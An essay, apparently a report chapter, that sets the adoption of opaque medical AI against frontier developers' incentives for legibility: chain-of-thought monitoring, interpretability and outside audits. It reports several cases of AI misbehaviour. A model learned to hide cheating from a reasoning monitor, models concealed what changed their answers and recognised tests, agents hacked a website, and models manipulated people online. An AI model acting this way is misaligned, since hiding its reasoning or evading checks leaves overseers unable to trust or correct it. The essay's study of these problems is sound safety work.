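Doctors took up language models faster than any of these tools, often without waiting for their hospitals to buy one. In a 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians by the American Medical Association, 66% used some form of AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier. About a fifth used it for visit notes or billing codes and a similar share for discharge instructions and care plans, but only 12% to help with diagnosis. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners that year and found that 20% used generative AI in their practice. Of those, 29% used it to write up appointments and 28% asked it for possible diagnoses. Use has almost certainly grown since then. OpenEvidence, a company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions with citations, said in 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians used the chatbot daily.

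Writing notes is an easy first use for opaque models, because the doctor was at the visit and can correct the draft. The models save less time than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two programs that draft notes from a recording of the visit, or to neither. One program cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

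The argument for using language models in diagnosis is their accuracy. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which uses language models to work through a case step by step. The system and a group of generalist physicians each started with a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time, as Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

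These gaps are far larger than the usual ones between regressions and machine learning on ordinary tables, although the measures differ. No legible model competes on these cases. Even INTERNIST-1, which attempted cases from the same journal in 1982, could not explain its reasoning. The hard cases are a severe test for generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but that does not easily explain the 33-point lead on ordinary emergency cases.

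The patients were simulated, so the study does not show what happens when doctors use the system with real patients. The nearest evidence comes from 15 clinics in Nairobi, where Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without a language model that checked their decisions, across 39,849 visits. Those with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference between the two groups in how patients said they felt afterwards.

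### Cited sources and written reasons

A language model can produce fluent reasons for its answer and cite papers in support, which makes it look more legible than a neural network that reads X-rays. If the model gives a dose and links to the guideline, a doctor can check the dose there. This verifies the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it, and for many questions a verified answer is all the doctor needs.

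But the citation has to support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on medical questions and found that between 50% and 90% of their responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Newer models probably do better, but a doctor can't tell which statements are unsupported without opening the sources, which takes up much of the time saved. A citation also can't show which contrary studies the model left out.

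Written reasons have a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier model, GPT-4 with vision, picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the right answer about as often as physicians did, but in 35.5% of the cases it got right, its explanation contained a mistake, most often about what was in the picture. If a model can describe a rash wrongly and still name the disease, the description probably didn't lead it to the answer.

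MAI-DxO leaves a fuller record because it has to request each fact and order each test. A doctor can see that it ordered a biopsy before a cheap blood test and object. Doctors can therefore review its actions as they would a colleague's, but it is still not legible in the way the Apgar score is, where the written reasons are the entire calculation.

### Prescribing in Utah

A pilot in Utah relies on limits and supervision instead. Becker's Hospital Review reports that since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for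 chronic conditions.

In these stages, as in Duke's silent period, people watch the system work before they rely on it. How much they can learn depends on the number of cases. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could be about 0.6%. (With no errors in n cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n.) That may be enough for a skin cream, but for a drug that can stop the heart, a regulator would want thousands of cases, and physician approval would have to stay in place for much longer.

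### Why some opaque models spread

The cases differ in what spoke for the model when hospitals and doctors took it up:

| Model | Had a legible rival? | Independent or trial evidence before wide use? | Saves staff time? | Who wanted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older mammography software | No | Little | No | Clinics, once Medicare paid extra |
| Deep learning in Swedish screening | No | Randomised trial | Yes, 44% of reading | Regional health services |
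| Eye screening | No | Trial with fixed targets | Yes, for eye specialists | Clinics and insurers |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Yes | No | No | Hospital managers |
| Sepsis Watch | Yes | Local testing | No | Emergency doctors |
| Note-writing programs | No | Limited | A little | Doctors and managers |

Money and convenience explain more about which models spread than trial evidence does. The old mammography software reached three-quarters of Medicare patients without trial evidence, while eye screening remained rare despite having it. Medicare paid clinics a fee for using CAD whether or not it found more cancers, and hospitals could switch on Epic's model with almost no effort. In both cases, the people who chose the software did not have to work through its false alarms. Swedish regions also buy software for radiologists to use, but they employ the radiologists and pay for treating the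 cancers, so a bad product would cost them money.

A large accuracy gap also helps opaque models get adopted, though its effect is hard to separate from the lack of a legible alternative. For images and free text, there is usually no usable legible model, and the alternative is a second radiologist or a busy doctor. Sepsis is the exception. Duke's leaders could have used a regression or a warning score, but they chose the network because they expected fewer false alarms.

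In nearly every case, doctors could also check what the software flagged, but this gave patients limited protection. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark and a nurse can see that a patient does not have sepsis, but neither gets any warning when the software misses a cancer or a case of sepsis. Legibility can help doctors catch what a model misses, as it helped the emergency doctors who noticed what the Pneumonia Severity Index left out.

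## Whether AI developers will pay for legibility

The language models that doctors use come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nobody can read these companies' most capable systems, called frontier models, the way a nurse can read an Apgar score. But developers can make frontier models more legible by keeping their written reasoning readable, finding ways to read the numbers inside them, or building a simpler kind of network from the start. Keeping the reasoning readable has required fairly little sacrifice so far, while networks built to be readable are much too weak to sell.

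### Written reasoning

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI model can read these steps and look for signs of cheating or a harmful plan. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from this text or from the model's internal workings.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations appealed to developers to keep models' chains of thought monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that on hard problems a model needs this text as working memory, so important steps are likely to appear there. The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a founder of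 Google DeepMind, were co-authors, but the appeal did not bind their companies to anything.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade other models' reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored high on both. A high score means the text is sufficient to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues therefore want separate tests for models that might deliberately evade a monitor.

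A model's written reasoning can differ greatly from the process that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a doctor reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

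Developers keep a model's reasoning readable partly by limiting how they train it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on a programming task, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning directly, even where that training would improve the model's behaviour in the short run. Medicine doesn't have this problem, because objecting to a risk score's weights doesn't change them.

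Readable reasoning can also take extra computing. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, performs equally well and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing in total. Suppose, with invented prices, that the large model writes 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for a task at $10 per million, which costs 0.5 cents. The small one writes 4,000 tokens at $2 per million, which costs 0.8 cents. A company with a billion such tasks a year would pay $8 million instead of $5 million, and its customers might wait longer for answers.

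Guan and colleagues also found that the amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then in use had not noticeably harmed monitorability. But a year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found a similar decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning gives a monitor less information.

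This weakens Korbak's argument, since a model that can solve a problem silently no longer needs to write out its reasoning. Such a model can also answer faster and more cheaply by skipping the written steps, so a developer that insists on them gives up more speed and money than it did in 2025.

Some of the damage may come from training that developers could change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz writes that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Baker's experiment had given developers reason to avoid this kind of pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that directly targets monitorability, so developers may be able to recover part of what they lose.

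Another proposal, in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), is to train a separate model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Developers could then use whatever form of reasoning worked best. But the translation would be an after-the-fact explanation, and somebody would have to check that it was accurate.

### Networks built to be readable

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do one simple task. What remained is called a circuit.

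*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model did that task badly, which is good evidence that it had been using the circuit.

One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. The circuit works as follows:

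1. It records whether the opening mark was single or double.
2. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is.
3. At the end of the quotation, the model looks back to the opening mark and copies its kind.
4. It writes the matching mark.

A programmer can check all of this, much as a doctor can check a points score. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the individual weights remaining in sparse models have a meaning a person can state, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

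OpenAI's researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for larger models, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. One of the researchers, Leo Gao, told *MIT Technology Review* that their sparse model was perhaps as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018. The Pittsburgh pneumonia team gave up far less for a legible model, perhaps 0.03 in AUC.

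OpenAI also tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one through "bridges", which convert the internal numbers of one into those of the other. A company could then sell the ordinary model and study the sparse one. This would be much cheaper, but the readable model would again be a stand-in for the one customers use.

An earlier attempt at Anthropic shows how a small loss of performance can be misleading. In 2022 its researchers changed the function that each neuron applies, which made more neurons readable but the model less capable. An extra processing step restored the lost performance and seemed to keep the gain in readability. The researchers later suspected that this step worked partly by letting the model mix concepts again in weaker signals, where the mixing was harder to notice.

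### Reading ordinary neurons

Developers would have to give up much less for legibility if researchers could interpret ordinary networks directly. Many researchers had given up on this because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied the second network instead.

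In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimates that, in one open language model, about 90% of these signals have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata now thinks a famous neuron in an older image model, which had seemed to respond to both cats and cars, was detecting a V shape that the two share.

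Cammarata also retrained that image model with improvements that engineers had invented to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to read, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Rudin would expect this kind of result, in which readability required no sacrifice, although the model is small by current standards.

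Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the features from a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron became active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in each case it added the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

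In Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron signals in the parts of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

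Even if people can read individual neurons, the model as a whole is still far from legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 4,800 hours to read the neurons for one token in the largest model. Software can do much of this reading, but people would then have to trust the software.

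Other specialists were cautious, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that some readers have taken it too far.

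With these findings, researchers can look inside a model without the second network, and the developer doesn't have to weaken its product. But researchers can't yet depend on what they find there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model.

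The large companies have become less ambitious about full legibility. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now puts more effort into finding the causes of bad behaviour and catching it as it happens.

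One of Anthropic's tools for this turns a model's internal numbers into plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put the numbers into words and another to reconstruct the numbers from those words. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must contain. But the training doesn't require the words to be true, so this too is an after-the-fact explanation, and the team checked its main findings by other methods.

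### What outsiders can check

Researchers at Michigan could find out for themselves that Epic's sepsis model did badly there, because they had its alerts and the patients' outcomes. Outsiders can test a frontier model in a similar way once it is on sale, but they depend on the developer to learn how it was trained, how well the company monitors it, and what more advanced models are doing inside the company.

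In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals that Anthropic did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

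Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples included only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published report would therefore have given outside readers too good an impression of the monitoring, much as Epic's own accuracy figures gave its customers too good an impression of its model.

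METR got far more access for two reviews that it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this assessment, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors.

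The reviews are still useful, because METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But another expert can't repeat the reasoning, whereas Ewen Harrison's team could reproduce Britain's liver score in a public calculator. Readers have to trust METR, which has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

Some critics don't think this is enough. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank supervisor works for the state and can order the bank to change. Amodei's comparison seems too generous to Anthropic, though METR's reviews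 were not flattering. METR also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Who would pay

The incentives differ from medicine's on nearly every point:

| Question | Medicine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model? | Hospitals, guideline committees, public payers | The developer, while training it |
| Who gains from accuracy? | Patients, and payers who also fund treatment | Customers, and the developer's own research |
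| Who bears the errors? | Patients, then doctors and hospitals | Customers and bystanders, then the developer |
| Does the law reward legibility? | A little | Hardly at all |
| Is there a legible rival? | Usually for tables, not for images | No, but some models have more readable reasoning |

The most important difference is probably who chooses the model. A guideline committee can choose between CURB-65 and the PSI. A company buying a frontier model chooses after the developer has decided how to train it, and may not see its reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers a summary and hid the model's full reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Customers are unlikely to pay extra for legible reasoning if only the developer can see it.

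AI developers also gain from capability because they use their models to do AI research, whereas a better medical model, such as one for sepsis, does not help anyone build the next one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes criticism of Anthropic by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who points out that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. A developer that accepts a weaker model for legibility may therefore fall behind on the next model too.

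Some of the people harmed by errors never chose the product. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others in which Anthropic's models manipulated people online. The Swedish regions pay for the cancers their software misses, but a customer who sends an AI agent onto the internet has little reason to worry about the owner of a website it might attack.

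The law does little to correct this. The Cures Act exemption covers only medical software, and a developer can qualify for it by describing an opaque model well. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require readable models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists work on transparent reasoning as one example of a safety measure developers might use. The new European liability directive could do more, because its presumption of a defect can count against an opaque system.

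### Two ways it could go

AI developers could plausibly profit from legibility, because some kinds cost little to provide and buyers could ask for them. Medicare's extra payment for mammography software showed how quickly a large payer can change what a market uses. A government could buy only models that score well on a measure like the one Emmons and colleagues propose, or an insurer could charge less to cover those models. If insurance for a bank's AI agents cost $1 million a year and readable reasoning earned a 20% discount, the bank could spend up to $200,000 a year on the extra computing without losing money.

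Developers also have selfish reasons to keep their models readable. When a model attacks a real website, the company needs to know why before it can fix the fault, and Lindsey expects to need more such investigations. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because they could read what a model had learned, and a company running thousands of agents has more such problems to find.

Anthropic has accepted commercial costs for safety before. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed several from the past year, including delaying its Mythos model, maintaining strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. His summary of the list doesn't include training a less capable model so that people could read it.

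Developers may be unwilling to give up capability for legibility because they are racing to build more capable models. Benton, who signed the 2025 appeal while at Anthropic and left in 2026 to join METR, thinks that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model but released Astra anyway.

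Medical imaging is also a discouraging precedent, because hospitals had no legible alternative to choose. Customers who want an AI system to write software have no legible alternative either, and a sparse model about as capable as GPT-1 will not give them one. On the present evidence, developers will probably keep paying for readable reasoning while it costs them little more than computing, but they are very unlikely to pay what sparse models cost. Keeping reasoning readable will be harder if a faster model can do most of its reasoning without writing it out. A single company could hardly refuse to build such a model unless its competitors also refused or a regulator prohibited it.

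### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Medicine could often do without legibility because a model could be tested thoroughly on one question, as Sepsis Watch was at Duke. A frontier model may do tasks as different as writing a contract and running a chemistry experiment, so its developer can't test every use beforehand. For many tasks, nobody has a correct answer to check the output against.

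A test may also fail to show how the model will behave later, because language models, unlike mammography networks, can often recognise a test. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where its internal numbers indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, although it had not written this down. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

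Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see harm in only one of every 10,000 tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

Unlike aspirin, an AI model may recognise that it is in a trial and behave differently, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge frontier AI by trials alone, as Alex John London would judge medical models. The developer needs some way to tell whether the model recognised the trial, and the model's written reasoning will not always reveal it. Reading the model's internals is one of the few other ways to find out, so even a developer that cares only about test results has some reason to pay for it.
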